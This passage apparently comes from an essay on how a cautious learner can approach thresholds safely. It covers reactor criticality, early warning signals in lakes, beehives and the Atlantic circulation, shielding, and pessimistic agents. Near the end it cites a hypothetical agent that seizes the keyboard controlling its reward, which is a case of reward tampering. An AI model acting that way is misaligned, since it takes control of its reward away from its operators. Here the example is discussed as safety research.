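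A record of sudden change over time isn't enough to identify a fold, because the cause may have changed suddenly too. If a factory spills a year's worth of waste into a lake in one day, the fish may die that day even if the number of deaths rises smoothly with the amount of waste. To identify a fold, researchers need to compare the state with its cause, and ideally see whether the state recovers along the same path when the cause recedes. A very steep but reversible change would also look like a jump in sparse data. A learner that took large steps could cross a fold or a steep reversible change without warning, but would have a better chance of recovering from the reversible change.

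A population can also die out without any jump in size. Suppose its size x follows dx/dt = x(r − x), where r falls as conditions worsen. While r is positive, the population settles at x = r, and when r reaches zero, so does the population. The settled size has a corner there, like the radiation curve with a threshold, but it never changes by more than 1 per unit of r. Proverbio and colleagues found the same general pattern, known as a transcritical bifurcation, in three models of honeybee colonies. In these models, the healthy colony shrinks steadily to nothing as the death rate of foraging bees rises. The loss of the colony is permanent, but a learner can measure the decline before it happens.

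Even then, an observer can watch the wrong variable. Proverbio and colleagues analysed records from ten hives in northern Italy, five of which were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers can easily monitor the temperature inside a hive, which bees hold near 35°C in summer. In two of the infested hives, the temperature stayed steady between August and October while the colonies shrank. The number of bees showed the decline, but a trained observer had to inspect every comb at night to estimate it.

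## The case that sudden transitions give warning

Engineers who start up a nuclear reactor locate a dangerous threshold before they reach it. In uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. Let k be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Below k = 1, every chain reaction dies out. Just above 1, the reaction grows by itself slowly, but if k rises by even another hundredth, it grows far too fast to control.

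Suppose a neutron source feeds an assembly in which k is below 1. Each neutron it supplies leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, the same sum as for the power plants that disconnected one another. This total, called the multiplication, is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. A curve that shoots upwards like this is hard to extend by eye. But the inverse of the multiplication is simply 1 − k, or 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and it reaches zero at the threshold. If k rises steadily as engineers add fuel, the inverse falls in a straight line, and two measurements show where the line will end. Nobody needs to know k, because the reading of a nearby neutron counter is proportional to the multiplication.

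Enrico Fermi's team used this method in Chicago in 1942 to build the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that grew layer by layer. Every night they left an indium foil near the centre, then measured in the morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. As Fermi (1952) explains in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the foil's activity would have grown with the square of the pile's radius if k had been exactly 1 for an endless pile of the same material. He divided the squared radius by the activity. The result fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and the curve reached zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57, with strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in place. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

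Straight lines through pairs of Fermi's measurements show how the forecast improved.

| Layers measured | Fermi's values | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 390 and 270 | 47.5 |
| 25 and 36 | 270 and 149 | 49.5 |
| 36 and 45 | 149 and 70 | 53.0 |
| 45 and 51 | 70 and 25 | 54.3 |
| 51 and 54 | 25 and 9.5 | 55.8 |

The early forecasts were wrong by up to eight layers, but they all put the threshold closer than it was. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes similar wartime measurements on uranium spheres, made with a method laboratories still use. Estimates of the critical mass varied widely while the spheres were small and improved as neutron multiplication rose.

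### When the line bends

The plot is usually a curve, and some curves instead overestimate the critical mass, according to *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In a worked example from *Subcritical Multiplication*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, operators withdraw a reactor's control rods two inches at a time. Over the first two inches the inverse falls only from 1 to 0.909. A straight line through those points reaches zero at 22 inches, but the reactor becomes critical at about 13. The forecast made after the next measurement, at four inches, is right.

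TU Dresden's *Critical Experiment* (2015), a manual for a training reactor, limits step size to protect against this. Students raise one half of the reactor core towards the other. In one step, they may cover at most half the estimated distance to the threshold, and never more than 10 millimetres. The 10-millimetre limit matters because, in the rod example, the halving rule alone would have allowed a move from two inches to 12, one inch short of criticality.

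Students must also let the neutron count settle before each reading. After a step, the count approaches its new level at a rate proportional to 1 − k, so it takes a hundred times as long to settle at k = 0.999 as at 0.9. A student who reads the counter too soon gets a count that is too low and an inverse that is too high, and so places the threshold too far away.

The steps shrink near the boundary as SafeOpt's do, but for a different reason. Physics gives the engineers the approximate shape of the approach, so they don't need a Lipschitz constant, but they still need to take measurements. *Criticality Accidents* describes a test in which the staff installed a whole section of the assembly at once and then moved the core into its reflector without measuring the multiplication on the way. An earlier mock-up had led them to expect a minor change, but the change was about ten times the margin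 between a reaction that just sustains itself and one too fast to control. The safety system shut the assembly down before the core was fully in place.

### Slower recovery near a fold

A system near a fold also takes longer to settle. In the fold equation, dx/dt = −(x² + λ), suppose something pushes x a small distance u away from its stable state at √|λ|. Substituting x = √|λ| + u gives

du/dt = −2√|λ| u − u²,

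and the last term is negligible when u is small. The disturbance therefore shrinks at a rate of 2√|λ|. At λ = −1 it halves in 0.35 units of time, and at λ = −0.01 in 3.5. At the fold itself the rate is zero.

This is critical slowing down, and an observer can detect it without pushing the system, because random disturbances do the pushing. Suppose they add variance to x at a rate of σ². Recovery removes variance at twice the recovery rate times the variance already there, and the two balance when

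variance = σ² / (4√|λ|).

Slow recovery also makes each measurement resemble the one before. The correlation between two values of x taken a time Δ apart, called the autocorrelation, is

exp(−2√|λ| Δ).

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) starts from these formulas, which hold for small disturbances and a slowly changing λ.

| λ | Recovery rate | Variance, in units of σ² | Autocorrelation at Δ = 1 |
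|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| −0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.82 |

Between the first row and the last, the variance rises tenfold.

The square of the recovery rate is 4|λ|, so it falls to zero in a straight line as λ rises steadily. That line can be extended, as in the approach to criticality. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, describe how to use this to forecast the date of the transition. An analyst estimates the recovery rate from the autocorrelation in a moving window, squares it, fits a line to the recent values and finds where the line crosses zero.

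This would help the learner that spent 1,000 units of time at λ = −0.25 and another 1,000 at −0.16 without seeing a collapse, because x varies 25% more at −0.16 than at −0.25. The learner needs about 320 independent measurements at each level to distinguish a rise of that size from chance. Measurements three time units apart are nearly independent, so 1,000 units at each level are just enough.

Forecasting the position of the fold is harder. The squared recovery rates are 1 and 0.64, and a line through them reaches zero at λ = 0, the fold's true position. But if the learner infers the rates from the variances, an error of one standard error in either direction moves the forecast to −0.07 or to 0.20. In the second case, the forecast distance to the fold is more than twice the true distance.

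### Experiments that gave warning

In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued that slowing down might precede sudden changes in systems as different as lakes, the climate, financial markets and the human brain. This was attractive because an observer would need only a record of measurements from the system, not a model of it.

Laboratory experiments have confirmed that recovery slows near a tipping point. For *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) grew cyanobacteria under increasingly bright light. Too much light harms these microbes, but a dense population survives because its members shade one another. They repeatedly removed part of the population and timed its recovery, which took longer as the light approached the level at which the population collapsed.

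The best field evidence comes from a lake experiment that Pace, Batt and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*. They slowly fertilised two lakes and left a third alone. They planned to stop fertilising one of the two as soon as statistics such as variance and autocorrelation passed limits set in advance. When that happened, they stopped, and the lake soon became similar to the unfertilised one. They kept fertilising the other lake, which had a large algal bloom.

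Like the researchers, a cautious learner would want to approach a transition, notice it coming and turn back. But only one lake received each treatment. The researchers also knew which transition to expect and what to measure, and they controlled the fertiliser that was causing it.

### Lakes and beehives outside the laboratory

Proverbio and colleagues set three separate conditions for a warning: the system must be of a kind that slows down before it changes, someone must be able to measure the slowing in time, and the measurement must distinguish systems that will collapse from those that won't. The fertilised lake met all three, which is unusual.

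*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes were critical transitions, and different levels of the food web in the same lake often changed in different ways. Most warning signals did no better than chance, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data. Signals that combined several measurements did slightly better than single ones, while a machine-learning method did poorly. Much of the difficulty arises because a lake that changes abruptly without a critical transition may have no slowing to detect, however well it is measured.

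The theory is more favourable for honeybees. In the three colony models that Proverbio and colleagues studied, the recovery rate falls to zero as the colony dies out. They simulated one of these models to find how much data an observer would need. With records of up to 10,000 days, variance and autocorrelation gave a statistically significant warning after about 1,600 days. That is more than four years, which is longer than an infested colony usually survives. With a one-year record, neither measure gave a lasting warning, however often the observer took measurements.

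They then tested the signals on the temperature records from their ten Italian hives, five of which collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation often rose, especially in the infested hives, as the theory predicts. To test whether these signals could predict collapse, they calculated how well the trend in each statistic separated the hives that collapsed from those that survived. The score can be read as the probability that a collapsing hive shows a stronger warning than a surviving one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

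| Statistic | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance did worse than chance on the daily data because it tended to rise more in the hives that survived. Mean temperature, which is not a measure of slowing down, did best. Even its score of 0.66 is weak evidence, because with five hives in each group and one value per hive, a useless statistic would score at least that high about one time in five.

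Proverbio and colleagues offer several explanations. The mites may have spread too quickly for a method that assumes slow change. Unlike the random fluctuations in the formulas, those in temperature were strongly correlated from one reading to the next even in healthy hives, which hides any further rise in correlation. Temperature was also a poor guide to the number of bees.

The usefulness of slowing recovery as a warning also depends on the type of transition. In the model dx/dt = x(r − x), the population shrinks steadily to nothing as r falls to zero. The recovery rate and the settled population both equal r, so timing the recovery adds nothing to a count of the population. Slowing is most useful near a fold, where the system may still look healthy.

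### Measuring the wrong quantity

Even when a system slows down, the quantity being measured may not show it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen study a measurement that mixes x, which is approaching a fold, with a second variable that fluctuates steadily and plays no part in the transition. The variance of the mixture is the sum of x's contribution, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero, and the second variable's contribution, which stays constant. The warning still comes eventually, but the constant contribution can hide it until very late.

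Suppose the constant part is ten times the variance that x contributes at λ = −1, and an alarm goes off when the total variance has risen by 50%. The alarm would go off at λ = −0.44 if x were measured alone, 56% of the way to the fold, but at λ = −0.024 for the mixture, 98% of the way. An analyst who calculated the remaining distance as if the mixture were x would overestimate it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a lack of warning signals doesn't rule out an approaching transition.

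Some measurements give no warning. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that as an object with inertia approaches the fold, the variance of its position grows without limit while the variance of its velocity stays the same.

*The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points* (Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to choose what to measure. When random disturbances push a system unusually far from its stable state, it tends to move towards the point of no return, and this tendency grows stronger as the stable state and the point of no return get closer together. The best measurement is therefore one that changes a lot along the line between them.

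In a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the strength of the warning before a collapse depends on which quantity is measured. The circulation is the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold deep water south. The model has two variables, the difference in temperature between the tropical and polar ocean, T, and the difference in salt content, S, both scaled by their effect on the water's density. The strength of the circulation is T − S. As the model approached collapse, the variance of T − S doubled, the variance of T + S rose much more and more consistently, and the variance of 2T − S hardly changed. Someone without the model would have no obvious reason to measure T + S rather than the strength of the circulation itself. This removes much of the appeal of using variance as a warning, which was that it seemed not to require the fairly good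 model needed to locate the point of no return.

Another approach is to measure many parts of a system once instead of one part many times, which is faster and so helps when conditions are changing quickly. But in Masuda (2026), *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, the variance between parts has two sources. The parts fluctuate, and the variance from these fluctuations can grow without limit near a tipping point. The parts also have lasting differences, as large and small towns do, which may shrink or grow for unrelated reasons. Subtracting each part's normal value, measured far from the tipping point, helps isolate the fluctuations. Masuda also shows that a fluctuation that moves every part up or down together adds nothing to the variance between them. If the system becomes unstable in this way, the variance in a single snapshot won't reveal it. Other popular statistics,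 such as skewness, may rise near one tipping point and fall near another.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The most prominent forecast based on critical slowing down concerns the real Atlantic circulation. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), by the same two Ditlevsens, estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2057 if emissions continued on their present course, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. Continuous direct measurements began only in 2004, so the paper used sea surface temperatures recorded since 1870 in an area south of Greenland. It treated their rising variance and autocorrelation as signs of an approaching fold and extrapolated these trends to estimate the date of collapse.

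Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They repeated the calculation with other temperature datasets and other ways of inferring the circulation's strength, and obtained tipping dates between 2050 and 8065. They also pointed out that better measurement coverage can change the variance and autocorrelation of a temperature record even if the ocean doesn't change. Nineteenth-century ships took few measurements, and later researchers filled the gaps by estimation.

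Slowing down may also be an unreliable signal. Lohmann and colleagues cite a simulation with a detailed climate model in which the circulation's strength showed no slowing down before it collapsed. They warn that, with so many climate variables to choose from, researchers may find some that show slowing down by chance.

The criticism weakens the predicted date much more than the concern about a collapse. A range that runs to the year 8065 doesn't show that the circulation is safe, because a collapse could still happen this century even if the method can't detect it in advance. But the 70-year confidence interval is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty about which records to use and whether a fold is coming at all.

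Extrapolation can fail even with perfect data. Ashwin and colleagues note that a trend may fit very well over a long period without continuing to the tipping point. The trend is a straight line only if conditions keep changing at the same rate and the system is close enough to the fold for the simple equation to apply. A different part of the system may also become the least stable, and the old trend would then no longer track the part most likely to tip.

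When a slow system affects a faster one, the two may give very different amounts of warning. Suppose the slow system approaches its tipping point over centuries, then collapses within decades and pushes the faster system over a threshold too. An observer may have centuries of warning about the slow system, but the faster one may show no sign of trouble until the slow one is already collapsing, which leaves decades at most.

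### Chance, speed and single blows

Critical slowing down signals that a stable state is about to disappear, so it may not occur when something else causes the collapse. In the noisy fold example, random disturbances eventually cause a collapse even if λ stays at −0.09. The recovery rate stays at 0.6, and the variance has no upward trend. A learner that had measured faster recovery at other levels would know that this level was riskier, but it would get no warning of the collapse itself.

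A collapse caused by fast change is harder to anticipate, because tests under fixed conditions don't reveal it. In the earlier example, dx/dt = 1 − (x − s)², the recovery rate is 2 at every fixed s, although the system collapses if s rises faster than 1 per unit of time. The recovery rate drops only while s is rising. At a steady rate of rise r, it is 2√(1 − r), which is 1.4 when r is 0.5 and 0.2 when r is 0.99. A learner could therefore detect the limit in advance if it raised r gradually and measured the recovery rate along the way, but not if it went straight from 0 to 1.1.

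A single large shock can also push a system past its point of no return. Hastings and colleagues give the example of an object from space that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and contributed to a mass extinction. No one could have predicted the impact from earlier measurements of the Earth's climate.

The recovery rate helps show how large a shock the system could survive. In the fold equation, the distance from the stable state to the point of no return is 2√|λ|, the same number as the recovery rate. A collapse takes a push of 2 units at λ = −1, but only 0.2 at λ = −0.01. Slow recovery also makes repeated shocks more dangerous. Hastings and colleagues note that several shocks, each too small to do lasting damage, can together cause a collapse if they arrive before the system has recovered. So a learner has reason to back away from a system that recovers slowly, even if no fold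 is coming.

### False alarms

Researchers have often tested warning signals on records that end in a known collapse. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found slowing down before all eight ancient climate shifts they examined. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show how often the same statistics rise when no shift follows. Ashwin and colleagues add that analysts who already know the outcome can choose the variable, filtering method and alarm level that give the clearest signal.

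*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that selecting which records to study can create a false warning signal. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a fold and selected those that had collapsed by chance. The selected records contained more false signs of an approaching fold than usual. Experiments avoid this problem when they include several copies of each system, some that collapse and some that don't.

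Real slowing down can also cause a false alarm if conditions stop getting worse. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a system with a fold at λ = 2. In some runs λ rose from 0 to 3 and the system collapsed, while in others λ levelled off at 1 and it survived. The recovery rate fell by about a third in the surviving runs, so the system did become less stable even though it never collapsed. In this simple case, their method can often tell the two kinds of run apart if it doesn't forecast too far ahead.

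When collapses are rare, even a good alarm gives mostly false warnings. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 lakes will collapse in the next ten years. An alarm that goes off for 80% of those lakes and 10% of the others will give 80 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so only about one warning in 13 will be followed by a collapse.

A learner that must never cause a catastrophe can tolerate many false alarms, which only reduce how much it explores, but not the 20 collapses that came without an alarm. It could make the alarm more sensitive, but the alarm may then go off whether or not a collapse is coming. In the beehive study, Proverbio and colleagues looked for the alarm threshold that best balanced missed collapses against false warnings, using their most accurate statistic, the decline in mean temperature. With readings every 20 minutes, the alarm went off in all five hives that collapsed, but also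 in all five that survived, because healthy hives cool down in autumn too. The median alarm date was 20 September for the collapsing hives and 23 September for the others.

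## The case for safety methods that do not assume smoothness

A learner that can't assume that actions similar to safe ones are safe, or that warning signs will precede a catastrophe, needs another basis for safety. It might have a complete list of each action's possible outcomes, know in which direction danger increases, or ask a mentor whenever the worst plausible outcome looks bad. It might practise where failures do no lasting damage, or work inside a system that can't fail catastrophically whatever the learner does. Each of these methods replaces smoothness with another assumption, which may also be false.

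### Shielding

A shield is a program that blocks every action that could lead to disaster and leaves the learner free to choose among the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield before learning starts, using a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of what each action can do. The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the learner would still have a way to avoid disaster forever.

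For example, a robot moves along a row of squares that ends at a cliff. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step it keeps its speed or changes it by one, then moves towards the cliff at the new speed. Each combination of speed and number of squares left before the cliff is a cell in a small grid, and a computer works backwards through this grid from the cliff.

The calculation starts by crossing out the cells where every choice takes the robot straight over the edge. These are speed 2 with no squares left, and speed 3 with none or one. Next it crosses out any cell where every choice leads over the edge or into a crossed-out cell. This removes speed 3 with two squares left, because braking to 2 uses both squares and leaves the robot moving too fast to stop. Another pass removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

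| Squares left | Speeds from which the robot can't be saved | Highest next speed the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | none | 2 |
| 6 or more | none | 3 |

When the robot has two squares left and a speed of 1, the shield blocks it from speeding up to 2. The robot would still be on solid ground after that move, but no later action could save it. The result resembles the speed limit that a control barrier function sets near a wall, but the calculation uses only a list of where each action leads, so it works however abrupt the harm is.

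The model can allow for more than one outcome of a move without anyone estimating how likely each outcome is. If the robot might slide one square farther than intended on any move, it needs five squares instead of three before it can choose speed 2, and nine instead of six for speed 3.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres, because three seconds at the full rate could bring the level to 99. Within these limits the learner can search for the settings that use the least energy, although nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

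Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a learner with a shield never breaks the safety rule as long as the real system fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some system that fits the model. The shield usually has to stay in place after training, because a learner whose dangerous choices are always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

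A shield requires a model of the environment, and the game built from that model can be very large. The game for the tank has 602 states, and a game for ten such tanks whose safety depended on one another could have about 6 × 10²⁷. The guarantee also ends if the environment does something that the model excludes, because that counts as a win for the learner in the game. A robot with a shield designed for dry ground could slide over the edge on ice.

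Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the model can be coarse. It can omit whatever doesn't affect safety, as the tank model omits heating, and including outcomes that never happen only makes the shield more cautious. This works well for a designer who is unsure whether there is ice, because they can include it in the model as a precaution, but a designer who has never thought of ice will leave it out.

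### Knowing only that more is more dangerous

Designers who lack a full model of a system may still know which way danger increases. With many cancer drugs, for instance, a larger dose is always at least as toxic as a smaller one. A relationship that never reverses direction is called monotone. If 40 milligrams is safe for a patient, monotonicity implies that every smaller dose is safe too, whether toxicity rises smoothly or in jumps.

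Even if toxicity never decreases as the dose rises, a safe result at 40 milligrams doesn't show that 41 is safe. Toxicity might stay negligible up to 400 milligrams or become lethal at 41. An engineer with plenty of spare parts can find the breaking load among 100 possible levels in seven tests, by halving the range each time and breaking a part whenever the load is too high. An engineer with one irreplaceable part can't find its exact breaking load by testing without breaking it.

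Algorithms that use monotonicity therefore make a further assumption. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) assumes that toxicity is also smooth to a known degree, and states that some smoothness is necessary for theoretical guarantees. Its algorithm chooses both a dose and a type of patient, defined by characteristics such as age. For each type, it finds the largest dose at which the statistical model's upper bound on toxicity is within the limit. It then tests the combination whose toxicity is most uncertain. With high probability, every test is safe and the algorithm finds the highest safe dose for each type, to a chosen accuracy.

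SafeOpt never reaches a good action that lies beyond an unsafe gap. Monotonicity lets Losalka and Scarlett's algorithm get around such gaps. It can lower the dose to zero, which they assume is safe for everyone, switch to another type of patient and raise the dose again. It can therefore reach every safe combination of patient type and dose.

Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, treat a drug's benefit separately from its toxicity, because a larger dose isn't always more effective. To guarantee good results during the trial as well as safety, they need toxicity to rise at a known minimum rate, as well as slowly enough to meet SafeOpt's requirement. Otherwise toxicity could level off just below the limit, and the learner would struggle to find where it crosses. Telling whether toxicity is ε below the limit or ε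 above it takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy measurements.

Their algorithm tried no unsafe doses in a simulated trial of two drugs. Like most users of SafeOpt, they replaced the theoretical error bounds with a fixed number of standard deviations, in this case three.

Many dangers aren't monotone. Too little or too much insulin can kill a diabetic patient, and the water tank can fail by overflowing or running dry. Monotonicity can also fail when the danger depends on history. In the lake model, a level of fertiliser that kept the water clear before the collapse does not clear it afterwards. Losalka and Scarlett suggest that designers could build in a variable that controls how cautiously a machine works, such as a robot's speed. This often makes sense, though an aircraft stalls if it flies too slowly.

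### Acting on the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids unprecedented actions. The agent has a list of world models that predict its observations and rewards. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates as evidence arrives. Before acting, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models.

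Suppose an agent has three world models with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. The most probable model predicts that pressing a certain button earns a reward of 0.9, the second predicts 0.8, and the third predicts no reward ever again. All three predict 0.5 for leaving the button alone. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, so its worst case for pressing is 0.8 and it presses the button. If β is raised to 0.98, the agent must also consider the third model, and it leaves the button alone.

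An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor's behaviour, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor act if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero. The agent does not measure how far a situation is from familiar ones, as agents in some other mentor methods do to decide when to ask for help.

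The safety theorem covers any event E that a computer could recognise within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the initial probability of a particular world model. This model is identical to the real world until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever.

The proof works because this pessimistic copy and the true model make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier observation can favour one over the other. If the true model stays plausible, the copy does too. While the copy's probability is above 1 − β, the agent keeps considering it, and any plan that starts by causing E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

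Designers need only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened. They don't have to define E or give the agent examples of it. The agent also learns to do at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. But both results hold only as time goes to infinity, and Cohen and Hutter give no figure for how long the agent takes to approach them. The theorem also doesn't rule out the mentor causing E, or the agent causing it again afterwards.

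The required pessimism can be extreme. If the gloomy copy starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would make both the true model and the copy more probable. But the ratio of their probabilities never changes, so a copy that starts out far less probable than the truth will stay improbable regardless of the evidence.

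A more serious problem is that the proof applies only if the agent's list of possible worlds includes the real one. Cohen and Hutter can all but ensure this by including every world that a computer could simulate, but then no computer could run the agent. A list short enough to use would probably leave out the real world.

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Michael Cohen himself raised the further concerns that an agent pessimistic enough for people to trust might never do much better than its mentor, and that a practical approximation might lose the safety guarantee (michaelcohen, 2020). He also pointed out that the theorem covers actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to E later is a separate event, and it may be too hard to compute for the theorem to cover. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that it is unclear whether any method that ignores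 what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful.

In his post, Cohen had also argued informally that much less pessimism would be enough to prevent some dangerous behaviour. An agent might suspect that its reward depends only on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard, which would give it a reason to seize the keyboard. But if it also finds it plausible that its reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied, seizing the keyboard has a bad worst case. Cohen's doctoral thesis (2023) concludes that pessimism is a viable way to make agents safe, provided they measure their uncertainty well. The thesis includes a new kind of Gaussian process that estimates uncertainty faster but doesn't ensure that the truth is among the possibilities considered.

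### Failing somewhere else

A learner can also fail where failure does no lasting damage. It can crash in a simulator, break a scale model or study accidents that others have had. This assumes that whatever causes failure in those cases also causes it in the real system.

A simulator contains only the mechanisms that its programmers put in. The slender steel rod from the discussion of buckling, for example, bends sideways at a load of about 3.9 kilonewtons. A simulator that calculated only how the load compresses the steel would put the limit about twenty times higher, at 78 kilonewtons, where the metal starts to deform permanently. A learner could run a million simulated trials at 70 kilonewtons without a failure. The 3/n rule would then put the risk at no more than three in a million, but a real rod would buckle on the first attempt.

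More trials wouldn't help, because the simulator's equations leave out sideways bending. Adding bending may not be enough. If the simulated rod is perfectly straight and the load perfectly central, nothing pushes the rod sideways, and it can stay straight at loads that would buckle any real rod. The programmers also have to know that small flaws matter and include one.

A destructive test can reveal failure mechanisms nobody has thought of, because a real object is subject to all of them. But a small object may fail differently from a large one. A one-tenth scale model of a bridge, made of the same material, has a thousandth of the weight and a hundredth of the cross-section, so its own weight stresses it only a tenth as much. Engineers can correct for this by hanging extra weights on the model, but only if they know the full-size bridge's weight. The engineers of the Quebec Bridge had underestimated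 its weight, so a test on a scale model could have missed their mistake.

Loading specimens until they break also gives more information than showing that they survive a given load. If ten specimens survive a load of 80 units, the risk of failure at that load could still be as high as 26%. If engineers instead load all ten until they break, and the breaking loads average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, a load of 80 is four standard deviations below the average. This suggests a risk of about three in 100,000, but that figure assumes that breaking loads follow a bell curve even far below any load that broke a specimen.

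Accident records describe real systems at full scale, but they can't include a new kind of accident before it first happens, as with the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. They also help only if designers look back far enough, and the designers of the Fukushima plant did not.

The usual defence of simulators is that engineers can check them against reality, but checks can reveal a wrong number more easily than a missing mechanism. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), a safety guide for new nuclear plants, says designers should validate their computer codes and draw on experience from past accidents. Where they have too little data to quantify the uncertainty, they should vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. The IAEA also notes that the physics of an accident in which the core melts is completely different from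 that of milder accidents. A simulator that reproduces the milder ones perfectly may still be wrong about a meltdown.

### Making the crossing survivable or impossible

Engineers can also make the harm physically impossible. Suppose a learner controls the heating of a water tank that must never boil. With an electric heater, it needs some way to know when to stop. But if the heat comes from pipes of water at 80°C, no sequence of actions can boil the tank, because heat doesn't flow by itself from colder water to hotter. The learner then needs no data about boiling and can try any setting, but it can't do anything that requires water hotter than 80°C.

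Few systems allow such a complete solution, so engineers usually combine safety margins with several layers of protection. The IAEA's version of defence in depth has five levels, which prevent faults, control them before they become accidents, control accidents the designers planned for, limit the damage from more severe accidents, and protect people outside the plant. Each later level exists because the ones before it might fail, so the designers don't need to know exactly where the boundary is.

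One event can defeat several layers at once, as at Fukushima. Three independent layers that each fail once in a hundred demands would all fail only once in a million. But if a flood disables all three once in a thousand demands, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. Adding a fourth layer that the flood also disables would hardly change this. The IAEA lists undetected design mistakes, maintenance errors and poor protection against natural hazards among the typical shared causes. Its remedies include physical separation and using different types of equipment for the same job, though it accepts that full independence may be hard to achieve.

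Some safety layers replace a very large harm with a smaller one. In certain nuclear reactors, operators can release gas from the containment building around the reactor before the pressure bursts the building. This releases some radioactive material, though filters can reduce the amount. For a learner that must avoid every irreparable harm, such a layer is useful only if people can repair the smaller harm.

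For a few nuclear accidents, no reasonable measure could limit the consequences. The IAEA requires designers to achieve the "practical elimination" of event sequences that would release radioactive material in large amounts or too early to protect people nearby. Designers can show that a sequence is physically impossible, which the IAEA prefers, or show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. A claim of physical impossibility can't depend on active equipment or on people acting correctly.

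One such danger is that molten fuel could burst out of a reactor under high pressure and overheat the containment building. This can't happen in heavy-water reactors with pressure tubes, because the tubes fail and release the pressure before much of the core melts. Other reactors need valves to release the pressure, so their designers have to show that the accident is extremely unlikely.

The sudden failure of the main reactor vessel is a harder problem, because no later layer could cope with it. Designers must therefore show that it is extremely unlikely by choosing suitable materials, minimizing defects, understanding how defects grow and inspecting the vessel throughout its life. This approach relies partly on gradual change, since inspectors can find a crack in time only if it grows slowly enough.

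Operating experience alone can't show that catastrophic failures are as rare as safety goals require. For new nuclear plants, the IAEA gives a typical goal of less than a one in 100,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. By the 3/n rule, confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 years of reactor operation without core damage, far more than the world has accumulated. Designers therefore have to calculate the probability from models, and the IAEA doesn't accept a low calculated probability as sufficient evidence on its own.

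Designers can't eliminate a sequence of events that they haven't thought of. To reduce the risk of missing one, the IAEA asks them to search forward from each event that could start an accident to its consequences, and backward from each way the containment could fail to its possible causes. It also requires emergency plans even for plants whose designers have practically eliminated large releases. An emergency plan is reasonable when people can survive the failure of the other safeguards, but a learner that must never cause a catastrophe can't rely on one.

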